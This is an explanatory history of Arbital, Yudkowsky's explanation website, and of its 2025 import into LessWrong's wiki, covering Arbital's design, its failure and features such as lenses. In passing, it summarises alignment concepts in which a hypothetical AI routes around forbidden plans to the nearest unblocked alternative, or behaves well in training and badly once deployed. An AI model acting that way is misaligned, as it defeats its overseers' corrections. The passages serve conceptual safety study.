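# The import of Arbital into the LessWrong wiki and the wiki's 2025 relaunch

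## What Arbital was and why it stopped

On 20 February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, announced that it had moved the public pages of another website, Arbital, into LessWrong's wiki, along with some of Arbital's features. The team had rebuilt the wiki for this purpose and had worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. By then Arbital was barely usable. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody could create an account or log in, and that pages loaded slowly or not at all.

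Arbital was a website for explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who founded LessWrong in 2009, designed it, and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building it in 2015. They hoped it would do for understanding what Wikipedia had done for facts. Work on it ended in 2017 with most of the design unbuilt. By then its writers had produced many pages on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

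### The problem Yudkowsky wanted to solve

In the first public announcement of Arbital, in early 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone can look up the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia, but an ordinary reader has little hope of following its equations for Bayes' rule, the law of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. He did not blame Wikipedia, because an encyclopedia has one page per subject and no single page suits everyone. An explanation for a programmer loses a bright school pupil, and one that the pupil can follow bores a mathematician.

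A wiki cannot easily solve this by keeping several versions of each page. Readers find a Wikipedia article by searching for the obvious name, and they would have trouble finding the right one if every subject had a cluster of articles. Good explanations are therefore scattered around the web, and a reader who meets an unfamiliar word in one of them has to start searching again. The only systematic solution Yudkowsky saw in use was the university course, with a textbook that assumes the student has taken all the earlier ones. Arbital would offer versions of a page at different levels, short summaries that pop up over unfamiliar terms, and a button that plots a learning path to a concept.

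Yudkowsky's second ambition was to stop people from repeating the same disputes across the internet. He wanted each dispute to happen once, in one place, with its branches recorded beside some indication of who believes what. People could then say "just check Arbital" to settle the state of a debate, as they say "just check Wikipedia" to settle a population figure. He thought this was considerably harder than explanation, which he treated as the first step towards it. Andreev (2016) warned readers in *Arbital: fixing online discussion* that the site so far had only a basic comment system and that the rest was still a plan.

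The designers also wanted to change who decides what a page contains. On Arbital's page comparing it with Wikipedia, they objected that Wikipedia has no way to track which editors know a subject, so administrators with little expertise in it end up resolving edit wars. They planned to give each Arbital user a karma score that would track expertise. The team never built this system, which matters to the later dispute.

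### From the pitch to the shutdown

Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) is the fullest history of the project. Yudkowsky and two later team members, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, reviewed it before publication, but the opinions are Andreev's own, and he warned that his memory for dates was poor.

By this account, Yudkowsky first described the idea around the summer of 2014. Andreev thought it was a kind of giant mind map, looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge with software, found "a huge graveyard of projects" and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, when he had no better idea for a startup. Yudkowsky's track record suggested the idea had merit, and at worst the tool would be useful to Yudkowsky alone. Andreev later called this a big mistake for a company that meant to serve the general public. A product built for one user can work for many if that user works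 with it constantly and resembles later users. But Yudkowsky left many of the features he had asked for unused, and hardly anyone else writes explanations at his scale, except perhaps people who write college textbooks.

Yudkowsky designed Arbital and Andreev wrote all the code. Through 2015 they disagreed about how to develop it. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users. Yudkowsky believed that users couldn't give meaningful feedback on a product until they had used it, that he could tell when the design was right, and that he could bring in users once it was ready. Around April Andreev showed an early version to some people anyway. Their response was lukewarm, which he thought was because a design with so many interlocking parts was hard to explain. He later thought that spending a month or two on detailed drawings of the screens would have served both men's purposes.

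By the summer of 2015 Andreev saw the plan as five problems, which the team would tackle in roughly this order. The first was explanation, with one concept per page and software that would arrange pages into a sequence suited to each reader. The second was good, centralised debate. The third was notifying readers and writers of new comments, articles and proposed edits. The fourth was rating pages and comments in a way that was hard to game. The last was karma, a score for each user that would determine what they could do on the site. The team would also have to work out how a reputation in mathematics should count in art. Later that year Yudkowsky described the whole design in a 55-page document.

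At the end of 2015 the pair opened a private beta for MIRI. On the site's blog, Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016) reported a very positive reception and a plan to launch publicly by the end of March. But Andreev later recalled that it took many months before anyone at MIRI other than Yudkowsky slowly began to use the site. The next post, Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn* (2016), moved the launch to late April and gave the results of a survey at the end of Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, the showpiece of the announcement. Of the respondents, 77% wanted to learn other topics in a similar way, and 90% would definitely or probably send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule. They had all reached the end of the guide and chosen to fill in the survey, yet only 62% felt they had understood Arbital's core features. Andreev could not tell afterwards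 whether the format had helped or whether readers simply liked Yudkowsky's writing.

The blogger Drossbucket was less enthusiastic in a post from the time, *Examples first*. Drossbucket liked the idea of many explanations in one place but not the questionnaire that sorted readers into branching paths, and would rather have looked at the explanations and picked one.

Rogstad and Zolayvar joined around April 2016, more than a year after the start. According to Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* (2016), one joined as a co-founder and the other as the first engineer. The team now turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. It still mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but feared that a site only about that, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely accepted. It held a writing party, built a small community in a chat channel and let anyone submit a page to the mathematics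 section. The team spent much of its engineering effort on requisites, the system that recorded what each page taught and what it assumed. Andreev thought they worked on it far too long, using a set of about thirty pages that was too sparse to show whether the system worked.

At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers, who contributed a few pages every week, and roughly 50 to 200 readers a day. Most of those readers were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, so the traffic is weak evidence of interest in the new mathematics pages.

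In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the team concluded that things were going badly. The team relied on Yudkowsky to say which features to build and how, and he often overruled its attempts to decide for itself. He was not in the office every day, so work stalled while the team waited for him. Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar decided to run the product themselves and consult him occasionally.

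They soon gave up on growing a community around mathematics and went straight to the debate part of the plan. The new design was built around claims, which were propositions that readers could mark with a probability or degree of agreement and that bloggers could reuse across posts. LessWrong was in decline, and in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Andreev and Eric B (2016) proposed Arbital as the place where its scattered community could talk again. They had three full-time engineers, enough money for at least a year, and a closed beta that would admit people a few at a time. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point be archived and Arbital would officially replace it, but eight years later Arbital's pages were moved to LessWrong.

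Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that the discussion platform would not work either. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with it, and after a long argument they left. That spring, Andreev's *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) told the site's followers that he was starting over with Arbital 2.0, a blogging platform. He later described it as Tumblr for mathematicians, since almost no good blogging software handled mathematical notation well. He wrote to more than a hundred mathematics bloggers, got a fair number of enthusiastic replies, and built what he estimated was 70% of the software. From the summer he was unable to work on it, and by the end of the year he had stopped. In January 2018 he was closing the company and turning its software and rights over to MIRI.

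### The dispute over the cause

Andreev's account is that many people wanted to read good explanations but almost nobody would write them. He had heard a lot of enthusiasm for a site of intuitive mathematics, but was slow to notice that the enthusiasts all expected someone else to write it. Debate had the same problem. Under *What's up with Arbital?* he estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, and he was unwilling to do that work himself. He said the team had considered paying for explanations but decided that payment would not scale. In the *Arbital postmortem* he also described faults in management. Nobody on the team had the experience or inclination to recruit users, and he had accepted features and a strategy he did not understand.

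In the comments, Yudkowsky disputed the central point. When a reader suggested that Arbital had no good story about incentives, he replied, "I designed a solution from the start," and said that the team had not implemented it in time. He wrote that no version had reached a state where he predicted it would attract lots of users, and that he had told the team so. On this view, a shortage of writers was to be expected from a half-built product. The order of the five-part plan partly supports him, because the systems for judging pages and crediting users came last. But that order was also a weakness, because the plan needed volunteers from the first stage and did not reward them until the final ones. One commenter found it curious that the designers had pushed such features years into the future.

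Other readers thought the team could have learned the same lesson with far less work. One argued that every version of Arbital relied on many people creating content, and that each look at how users behaved gave evidence against this assumption. A commenter with startup experience suggested asking people to write explanations before building anything, and showing readers a hand-made web page to see if the format helped. The team had more or less asked people whether they liked the idea, and their warm answers were misleading. Asking them to write a page would have been more informative. But that test would have measured how willing people were to write without Yudkowsky's rewards, and he could fairly have answered that his design never depended on that.

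The most useful testimony comes from Qiaochu Yuan, whom the team approached in 2016 and who declined to write. He found it almost too easy to write for Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where he could fit an explanation to one person's confusion and quickly get thanks and votes. On Arbital, the audience was abstract, there was no obvious topic, and writers got little credit. This supports Yudkowsky, because it describes a capable writer who writes when the rewards are right. But Yuan had other objections that a reward system would not resolve. Someone who contributed a few pages to a long sequence had to depend on other people's explanations and fit into their framing, while someone who wrote the whole sequence had to keep all the earlier pages in mind while imagining a reader of the next one. Andreev had also found that explanations in separable modules are very hard to write.

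Wikipedia seems to contradict the view that people will not write for strangers without pay or a byline. A commenter named Jan, one of the first registered users of the Czech edition, argued that Wikipedia was written by a dedicated community rather than a random crowd. That community had its own hierarchy, social rewards, procedures for disputes and a real prospect of gaining power, and Jan saw almost no such thinking in Andreev's history of Arbital. Andreev conceded most of the criticism, but replied that Eric Bruylant, who had experience in the Wikipedia community, had done some of this work part time. He also thought that Wikipedia's writers have an easier task, because a page that teaches has to meet a higher standard than one that records facts.

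Another complaint was that Arbital kept people out. Readers of the 2017 post told Andreev that they had thought the site was invitation-only, that they could only propose comments for a page's owner to approve, and that the pages were too slow. He admitted that some pages took up to thirty seconds to load and that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. The restrictions were partly due to the missing karma system. Yudkowsky had announced that only selected invitees could edit and comment because the features for managing a crowd did not exist yet. However, the mathematics section accepted submissions from anyone from mid-2016, and the team wrote to forums and many individuals, but the section never had more than about a dozen regulars. The restrictions alone therefore seem a weak explanation for the low participation in that period. They may explain more about the discussion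 platform, which hardly anyone got to try.

In a comment under the postmortem, Andreev estimated that the team had tested about 15% of what Yudkowsky's 55-page document described, and noted that they had followed his direction for only a year and a half. Arbital's failure is therefore fairly good evidence that the part they built, with the publicity they gave it, would not attract writers, but it doesn't show whether the full design would have. The 15% estimate also suggests that a company of that size could not have built the full design, however sound it was. Oliver Habryka, who had worked at Arbital for a time and went on to lead the LessWrong team, doubted that anyone else could reconstruct what Yudkowsky had in mind from his written notes. Even after long conversations with Yudkowsky, people promptly proposed things that he thought were very bad ideas.

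A commenter asked Andreev which of Arbital's features LessWrong, which was then relaunching, might adopt. Andreev thought nearly all of them could be separated from the rest of Arbital, except the system that assembled sequences from requisites. He most missed the pop-up summaries and the claims. One of LessWrong's developers replied that he wanted both and was having to restrain himself from building them immediately.

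### LessWrong's wiki before 2025

LessWrong had its own wiki almost from the start; Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates it to 12 March 2009. The wiki was a companion site that ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and it stayed separate when a new team relaunched the forum on new code in late 2017. In the spring of 2020 that team added tags, which are labels that readers attach to posts. *Feature Update: More Tags!* (2020) explains that the team started with a single tag because posts on Covid-19 had grown to half of all new posts by mid-March. Each tag had a page with a description, much like a wiki article, and in September 2020 the team began to merge the old wiki into the new system. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 76 old pages that became new tags, 111 that merged with tags on the same concept, and 386 that became wiki-only pages,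 which explain something but cannot be used to label posts. The team kept the wiki-only pages apart so that people tagging a post would not have to choose among several nearly identical tags. *Latest and greatest wiki tag updates* announced that the job was finished and settled on the name "Wiki-Tag" for the combined system, so a page in it is called a "wikitag". Ordinary users could create tags but not wiki-only pages. In a 2024 exchange on *Multiuser wiki*, a page of the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, a team member said LessWrong had never really let people make personal wiki pages because there was no good place for readers to find them. The same person mentioned that Arbital was going through another round of "slowly rotting away".

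## Which pages were moved, and what was left behind

### Copies made by readers

Readers began saving copies of Arbital's pages more than five years before LessWrong imported them. On 6 June 2019 Emma Borhanian, who posts on LessWrong as emmab, published a copy of the site because the original was "unusably slow and hard to search". Borhanian announced it in *Arbital scrape* (2019) as a set of plain web pages that anyone could download and browse on their own computer.

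Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, thanked Borhanian in the comments. About a year earlier, Stevens had asked for a copy of Arbital's data, but the people then in charge said this was too difficult. To recover his own work, he would have had to scrape it page by page, which he had not bothered to do.

One reader noticed that the first version lacked a long dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning from evidence, and the live site only returned an error for that page. Borhanian restored missing pages in *Arbital Scrape V2* on 25 June, repaired the mathematical notation and the links between pages, and added the source code. The scrape also preserved data besides the text, such as the number of the latest edit to the page about Arbital itself and the names of the 25 users who had liked that page. One of them was Ben Pace, who later helped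 to move the site to LessWrong.

Another reader put the scrape online at obormot.net. Three days after the second version, a developer called clone of saturn announced an Arbital viewer on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong that was built for speed. A LessWrong team member later wrote that GreaterWrong's copy had been a really good resource to link to, though it lacked a large share of Arbital's features. In its copy of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide, for example, the instructions that once determined what each reader would see appear as raw code.

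One commenter on the first scrape thought this loss was small. He estimated, without giving data, that Arbital's elaborate features had never made the writing more than about 30% more valuable than it would have been in an ordinary format on an existing site. The mirrors show that people wanted the text even without the features, but by 2019 they had little choice.

### The move to LessWrong

By 2024 Arbital's search had broken too, and restrictions in Google's hosting service made it hard to repair. The LessWrong team decided to import the contents rather than keep the old site running. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* does not describe MIRI's share of the work. Andreev was turning Arbital's software and rights over to MIRI in 2018, so MIRI was probably the party that could provide the data and permission to use it.

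The team moved only public pages, so the private drafts that writers had kept on Arbital and never published were left behind. The team kept only part of the system for arranging pages into lessons, as a read-only display on the old pages.

The public pages kept much of their history. The imported copy of *More about Arbital*, for example, still has its editors' names, the date of its last change in July 2016, and links to the pages above and below it in Arbital's hierarchy. The import also preserved old discussions, such as Arbital users' comments on the wording of the Bayes' rule page. In one, a user whom the obormot.net copy identifies as Eric Rogstad asks why a sentence needs the word "Arbital" when the reader already knows which site this is. In another, a user complains that a passage is "Too Eliezer-voice" and wonders how Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, would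 put it.

Years of writing elsewhere on the web linked to arbital.com. For example, Yudkowsky's earlier introduction, *Bayes' Theorem*, opens with a notice that sends readers to the "vastly improved" Arbital guide. The LessWrong team planned to redirect each arbital.com link to the matching page on LessWrong once Yudkowsky had approved the result. The team expected that his approval might require substantial changes to the new pages. It set no deadline but hoped to finish within a few weeks.

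No available source states whether Yudkowsky approved or whether the redirects went live. There is indirect evidence that the redirects did go live. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for alignment research, has a copy of the Bayes' rule guide whose address contains Arbital's old name for the page and its old code for that version. A redirect would normally produce such an address, but the team could also have built these addresses in preparation and never switched the redirects on.

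The number of imported pages is also unknown. When the team merged LessWrong's older wiki in 2020, it published a list of the imported pages with a count for each type. Its announcement of the Arbital import gave no total, though readers can highlight the imported pages on the Concepts page, LessWrong's index of its wiki. A total would need some interpretation anyway, because the index of the obormot.net copy mixes finished articles with blog posts, propositions for readers to vote on, and a sandbox for trying out the editor.

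### What the pages contain

The LessWrong team estimated that Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, most of them on alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote about logarithms, odds and the algebra of groups, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contributed posts on how to control AI systems. Among the mathematics volunteers, Stevens wrote about group theory, Adele Lopez about vectors and geometric algebra, and Kevin Clancy about the theory of ordered sets. The index also credits a page of exercises on groups to the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, even though he explained why he had declined to write for Arbital.

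The mathematics pages are informal. Arbital gave every page a one-line teaser, which it called "clickbait", and the teaser for Zack M. Davis's page on eigenvectors ends with "you won't believe what happened next!" Soares introduced logarithms through a puzzle in which people buy objects for the information they can store. A coin, which can show two faces, costs $1. A wheel that can show any of ten digits should then cost between $3.32 and $3.33, because *n* wheels can show 10ⁿ different combinations and it takes about 3.32 × *n* coins to show as many. The logarithm of 10 to base 2, roughly 3.32, is therefore the number of coins one wheel is worth.

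The guide to Bayes' rule was the most ambitious of these lessons. Andreev, Rogstad, Yudkowsky and others wrote it for scientists, doctors, machine-learning programmers and anyone who is "a human being". Its most comprehensive route had twelve pages. The blog post *Back to Basics* (2018) recommended the guide to a friend who wanted to learn Bayesian statistics, and praised it for matching explanations to the reader's experience, using diagrams and explaining the same idea several times.

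The same example appears in several of the introductions. In Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, a doctor screens patients for an invented disease called Diseasitis, which 20% of them have. The test is a tongue depressor that turns black for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The problem is to find the probability that a patient with a black tongue depressor is sick.

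The simplest method is to count. Out of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of those turn the tongue depressor black. Of the 80 healthy patients, 24 also turn it black. That makes 42 black results, so the probability that a patient with a black result is sick is 18/42, or about 43%.

Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) reaches the same answer with odds, which he thought made the rule simple. Before the test there is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds are 1 : 4. A sick patient is three times as likely as a healthy one to produce a black result, since 90% is three times 30%, and so the likelihood ratio is 3 : 1. The rule is that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds:

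(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

If there are three sick patients for every four healthy ones, three in seven are sick, which is again about 43%. This form of the rule lets a reader do the calculation in their head and add a second test by multiplying again, if the second result depends on the first only through the disease.

Many of the alignment pages name and define a single idea so that people can refer to it in an argument. In the page on epistemic and instrumental efficiency, Yudkowsky starts by objecting that "smarter than you" is too vague a description of an AI to reason with. He instead calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if it never makes a mistake that the observer could have predicted.

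The epistemic half of the test is about beliefs. An efficient agent can be wrong about next year's oil price, but you cannot tell beforehand whether its estimate will turn out too high or too low. The instrumental half is about choices. If you think you have spotted a better way for the agent to get what it wants, you should conclude that you have overlooked something. A companion page applies the test to corporations. A large company knows far more than any of its employees, but employees often see its blunders coming, so by this test it is not a superintelligence.

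The page on the nearest unblocked strategy describes what happens when people try to correct an AI's plans by forbidding them. Suppose an AI's goal is to make people happy, and its makers discover that it intends to drug everyone, so they add a rule against that drug. The rule removes the top plan but doesn't change how the AI ranks the others. The second plan is probably very similar, perhaps using a slightly different drug, because similar plans usually share whatever made the first one score well. Each further rule pushes the AI to the highest-ranked plan that nobody thought to forbid.

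This argument assumes that the AI searches hard. A system that considers only a few ordinary options might never come across the loophole. Yudkowsky discussed that possibility separately and called it mild optimization. His example was an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and stops after painting one.

### The reading list

Arbital's pages had no fixed order because its designers had wanted software to work one out for each reader. The LessWrong team made an order by hand. On the day of the announcement, team members Ruby and RobertM published *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), a list of 38 entries with a line or two about each. It was published as both a wiki page and a post so that more people would see it.

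The staff picked about twenty pages that they found especially engaging and valuable, then ordered them by their own taste and the reactions of paid test readers. They aimed to put the best pages first, provided that someone reading from the top would not run into a major gap in their knowledge.

The list has two tiers of 19 entries. Ruby and RobertM described the first as "a good reading experience". All but three of its entries are about advanced AI. The exceptions are the Bayes guide, a page that derives the virtues of good science from Bayes' rule, and a set of questions and answers on economics for AI researchers worried about unemployment. The second tier contains pages they thought were equally careful but harder or of narrower interest. It begins with pages on sizes of infinity, the axiom of choice and category theory, followed by the dialogue on Solomonoff induction that the first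 scrape had missed.

"Advanced agent properties" appears in both tiers. The guide to logarithms is not on the list, although Ruby and RobertM described it as probably some of the best mathematical teaching material online. They also had to translate some terms because the field's vocabulary has changed since 2017. For example, what Yudkowsky called a "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well in training and badly once it is in use, is now usually called misgeneralization.

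Despite the title, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or its order. The list reflects what the LessWrong team and its test readers enjoyed and found useful, not Yudkowsky's view of which problems matter most.

### How readers received the texts

LessWrong users responded warmly. In the spring of 2025, GreaterWrong showed 279 points for the announcement and 207 for the reading list, compared with 90 for Borhanian's first scrape. These scores are not counts of voters, because LessWrong gives some users' votes more weight than others'. Many of those who voted for the announcement may have been pleased about the new wiki features rather than the old articles, so the reading list's score is the better measure of interest in the articles.

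The team also curated the list, selecting the post for wider attention. The curation notice called the pages excellent resources despite their age. Its writer already knew about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it, but came away with a crisper understanding. The idea of efficiency was new to the writer, who expected it to help in thinking about increasingly powerful AI. This account is specific and believable, but it comes from the team that chose the articles. In shorter comments, one reader called the pages "a tremendous resource", and another was glad to have easier access to some important history.

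It is unknown how far research in 2025 and 2026 has drawn on the imported pages. Later LessWrong posts that link to the announcement include a March 2025 news roundup and a May 2025 introduction to LessWrong's new feed, but both link to the news of the import rather than to an article. Citations would be an imperfect measure because ideas such as corrigibility and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, were already well known in the field, and researchers can discuss them without citing Arbital.

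Readers soon found that the list's link to the page on pivotal acts was broken, and the team repaired it. None of the links worked for someone who received the list by email, because the team had used shortened addresses that work only on the website. On one reader's phone, part of the table scrolled sideways.

A reader found a more troubling error on the category theory page, in the wording around "terminal object", and suspected that the import had caused it. The reader guessed that the author had linked the term and typed an "s" after the link to make it plural, and that the import had restored the singular. If so, the same error could occur on any imported page where an author had adjusted a linked term to fit the sentence.

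## Lenses, requisites and summaries: fitting an explanation to its reader

Arbital's writers expected the site to tailor what each person read. A beginner and a mathematician could start from the same link and read different pages in a different order. Lenses are the main part of this system that authors can still use on LessWrong, though the LessWrong team gave them a somewhat different purpose.

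### The devices on Arbital

A requisite was a unit of knowledge. Any page could serve as one, and an author could declare that another page required it or taught it. According to Arbital's help page on requisites, each one was "not known", "known" or "wanted" for a given reader, and new users started with everything at "not known". *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) described a section at the bottom of every page where readers could mark the page as understood. The site stored these marks and used them to check whether readers met the requirements of other pages. Andreev's example was a page on integrals that requires the page on derivatives. Readers who lacked a requirement could still read the page.

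A path was the sequence of pages that the software built from these records. Arbital's help page on paths lists the steps. Suppose a reader wanted to learn about integrals, and the software found a page that taught them but required derivatives. If the reader had marked derivatives as known, the search ended there. Otherwise the software added a page that taught derivatives, checked what that page required, and continued until every requirement was met. It then ordered the pages so that each concept came before the pages that needed it. If the requirements ran in a circle, it broke the circle at an arbitrary point.

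When several pages taught the same requisite, a scoring function selected the one with the fewest requirements, other things being equal. Authors whose pages were not selected could read that this was "technically a feature", because two pages that teach the same thing should be interchangeable. A writer's explanation could therefore depend on someone else's page, which was one reason Qiaochu Yuan never wrote the explanations the team had asked him for.

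Arbital could also change the text within a page. For someone who did not read logical notation, it could replace the formulas with words. *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016) showed different links to different readers. Those who had not marked the basics as known saw a link to a guide to the basics, and the rest saw links to more advanced guides.

A lens was an alternative version of a page, in a tab beside the main text. Readers switched to it themselves, so lenses didn't depend on a record of what each reader knew. In Andreev's example, the main page on derivatives uses limits and formal notation, while a lens explains the same concept with tangents and many pictures. Arbital's help page on lenses also recommended them for exercises, formal proofs and links to good explanations elsewhere. According to that help page, the main version should suit the people most likely to visit,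 but according to Arbital's guide for authors, it was always the most technical version.

Authors could label a page as a low-speed or high-speed explanation. Speed is separate from difficulty, since two pages can assume the same mathematics but differ in how long they spend on each step. Arbital's high-speed introduction to Bayes' rule covers the frequency version of the Diseasitis problem in a few sentences, while the slower route has a separate page on frequencies, with diagrams.

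A summary appeared when a reader hovered over a link. By default it was the first paragraph of the linked page, but authors could write one or more summaries of their own. Under the guide for authors, an idea that readers could pick up from its summary should not be a requisite. Requisites were for things readers had to learn first, and a proof could use many concepts that were not requisites. A page that mentioned the natural numbers, for example, could link to a page whose summary explained that they start at 0 and include no negative numbers, instead of explaining this itself.

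### The Bayes' rule guide as an example

Arbital's Bayes' rule guide starts by asking readers which of four cases fits them best. Each answer marked two requisites, one for the different forms of the rule and one for its implications, as wanted or not. The combination determined the reader's route.

| What the reader wants | Different forms | Implications | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic theoretical and practical understanding | Not wanted | Not wanted | 3 pages |
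| The basics, quickly, with algebra | Wanted | Not wanted | 1 fast page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | Not wanted | Wanted | 8 pages |
| Everything | Wanted | Wanted | 12 pages |

A reader who gave the third answer started with frequency diagrams, then read about relative odds and the odds form of the rule. The three-page route ended there. The eight-page route added five pages on what the rule implies, including why extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and how the rule explains the virtues of good science. The twelve-page route added four more forms of the rule, including one that uses log odds.

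The guide's source text lists the pages of each route, so the routes seem to have been worked out by hand. In *Creating a /learn/ link* (2016), however, Andreev wrote that readers who answered the guide's questions arrived at a page with a path that the software had generated for them. The guide for authors also mentions questions about logic and calculus, and a division of readers mainly by their level of mathematics. The four answers above include none of this except the mention of algebra. The team revised the guide several times over a few months, and the surviving version looks simplified. If so, the guide's popularity is some evidence for offering a choice of routes, but much weaker evidence for generating them automatically.

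Sorting people by mathematical level was difficult because it relied on how they described themselves. In a chat preserved in the comments on Arbital's main Bayes' rule page, Eric Bruylant, who worked on Arbital's community, said the team used "bad at math" to mean people with a psychological aversion to the subject, whom the site could not yet help. A user called Joe replied that some people would choose that description because they had never put in much effort. They might be unable to multiply two-digit numbers but would happily use a calculator. The site would have treated them as people it could not yet help, although they were the beginners it wanted. Joe suggested giving readers a list of problems they should be able to understand, even if they could not solve them.

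Readers could also have trouble with the controls. One reader who reached the closing page of Arbital's Bayes path wanted to give feedback and then start the next path, but could not tell whether to press the button marked "YES, I GOT THIS" before following the link. Pressing it first worked, but the reader never found out whether following the link straight away would have lost the feedback.

### What LessWrong kept

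On LessWrong, users can create lenses and custom summaries for any wiki page. They can add a lens from the three-dot menu beside the like button, and each lens has its own link, so people can share a particular version. If a page has several summaries, the hover preview shows them as titled tabs. One reader expected these tabs to be lenses, and a team member agreed that the two should probably look different. The confusion is understandable, since Arbital also showed a page's lenses in the hover preview to let readers choose the summary that suited them.

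Paths, requisites, speeds and the relationships between pages are available only on imported pages, in a limited form that nobody can edit. Someone writing a new lesson on LessWrong therefore cannot declare what it teaches or have the software place it in a path. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says the team wanted to preserve the structure of the old content, but gives no reason for not offering these features on new pages. Andreev had warned in 2018 that the path system would be the hard part to rebuild. It would also be of little use until authors had declared requirements for many pages.

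The imported copy of the Arbital guide still has its old instructions. It refers to "Arbital's technology" and recommends the "Say what?" and "Go faster" buttons for moving between pages. For the alignment articles, LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* gives every reader the same reading order, regardless of background.

### Lenses as a way to rewrite a page

Arbital used lenses mainly for readers with different backgrounds. Its editors had a "Needs lenses" tag, which Arbital's index defines as a request for an intuitive explanation on a page that had only a technical one. When a LessWrong reader asked in 2025 what lenses were for, Oliver Habryka answered instead that the central problem of any wiki, at least once people cared about it, was deciding which edits to accept.

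Habryka said that when he reads Wikipedia on a subject he knows well, he often feels that he could write a much better page. But this would take a lot of work, and the previous author would probably try to have it reverted out of attachment to the old version. On LessWrong he could leave the old text in place and write a new lens, which could replace it if readers liked it more. He also hoped that lenses would let individuals write in their own voices, because wiki pages tend to read as though a committee wrote them.

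This was a change of emphasis, as Arbital had already allowed rival versions. Its help page on lenses gives the hypothetical example of a badly written page about the television series *Rick and Morty*, with 150 likes. An editor who considers it beyond repair writes a new lens, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the main version.

If an editor on LessWrong tries the same thing, the rival lens starts with no likes, in a tab that readers have to notice and open, while the existing text appears first. On the imported copy of Andreev's *Arbital lens*, the main tab has a score of 8 and the short version a score of 2, so a few supporters could put a new lens on top. On a popular page this might take a long time, but readers could still open the new lens, whereas a rewrite that is reverted on Wikipedia disappears from the article.

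Ranking lenses by likes works better when they compete to be the best general explanation than when they serve their original purpose of explaining a topic to readers at different levels. A formal proof may be exactly what a small group of readers needs and still get few likes, so its low position isn't evidence of poor quality. Readers looking for a version at the right level have to go by the tab titles.

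It is less clear whether an editor who disagrees with a page should write a lens. Arbital told such editors not to. Someone who disagreed with a page's conclusion that humans cause global warming, for example, could vote against the conclusion or write a separate page. But LessWrong's announcement introduced lenses as "opinionated tabs" and did not repeat the restriction. Arbital also advised editors to make small improvements in the main text rather than in a new lens. That advice still makes sense, because someone has to keep every extra version up to date.

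The essayist Gwern Branwen had doubts about such systems before LessWrong built one. In his 2024 exchange with Habryka in *Multiuser wiki*, he wrote that he knew of no wiki with competing versions that had really succeeded, and he counted Arbital as a failure. Wikis usually have so few active editors that parallel versions spread them too thinly, and people soon abandon their own versions. He proposed putting one consensus entry at the top of each page and, below it, personal entries editable only by their authors. Under his plan, a personal entry would stay below the consensus entry unless someone copied it up, whereas a lens can displace the main text.

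In that exchange, Habryka worried that people divide subjects up differently. He thought wikis about video games did well because a game's code determines what counts as an enemy or a level. Lenses do not solve this problem, since two authors can write lenses on the same page only if they agree on what the page is about. LessWrong's decision to let users create wiki-only pages helps more, because an author who divides the subject differently can start a new page.

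Branwen's prediction is hard to check because there is no public count of the lenses users have written for new pages since February 2025. In the comments on the announcement, one reader asked how to make a lens and at first found no option for it in the menu, and another thought they might write something for the wiki. This shows some early interest, but not how many people went on to contribute.

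### The argument over the name

Several readers disliked the word "lens". One asked for something more descriptive, such as "variant" or "alternative". Another replied that these were too vague, because a lens was one person's opinionated view of a topic, and suggested "perspective". A third disagreed with that definition and remembered Arbital's lenses as versions for different audiences, such as machine-learning programmers or ordinary people. Someone then pointed out that the third reader had used "version" without seeming to notice, which suggested that it was the natural name, though perhaps too common to work as a technical term.

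Another objection was that "lens" suggests a view generated by software from a single text, when each lens is a separate text by a human author. One reader thought "perspective" was also a metaphor, since the word literally refers to a way of projecting three dimensions onto two, but still preferred it to "lens". The announcement had explained lenses as "tabs", and one commenter was happy with that. The disagreement was partly about purpose, since "version" suits a page for beginners and "perspective" suits the individual authorship that Habryka wanted.

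### Whether the devices mattered

Andreev was unsure whether the Bayes guide succeeded because of its format or because of Yudkowsky's prose. He pointed out in the *Arbital postmortem* that readers don't notice good tailoring, because they can't know how much worse their experience could have been. One reader wrote in the comments that the guide had taught them and their daughter to reason with Bayes' rule after they had given up on understanding it, but the prose could equally explain this.

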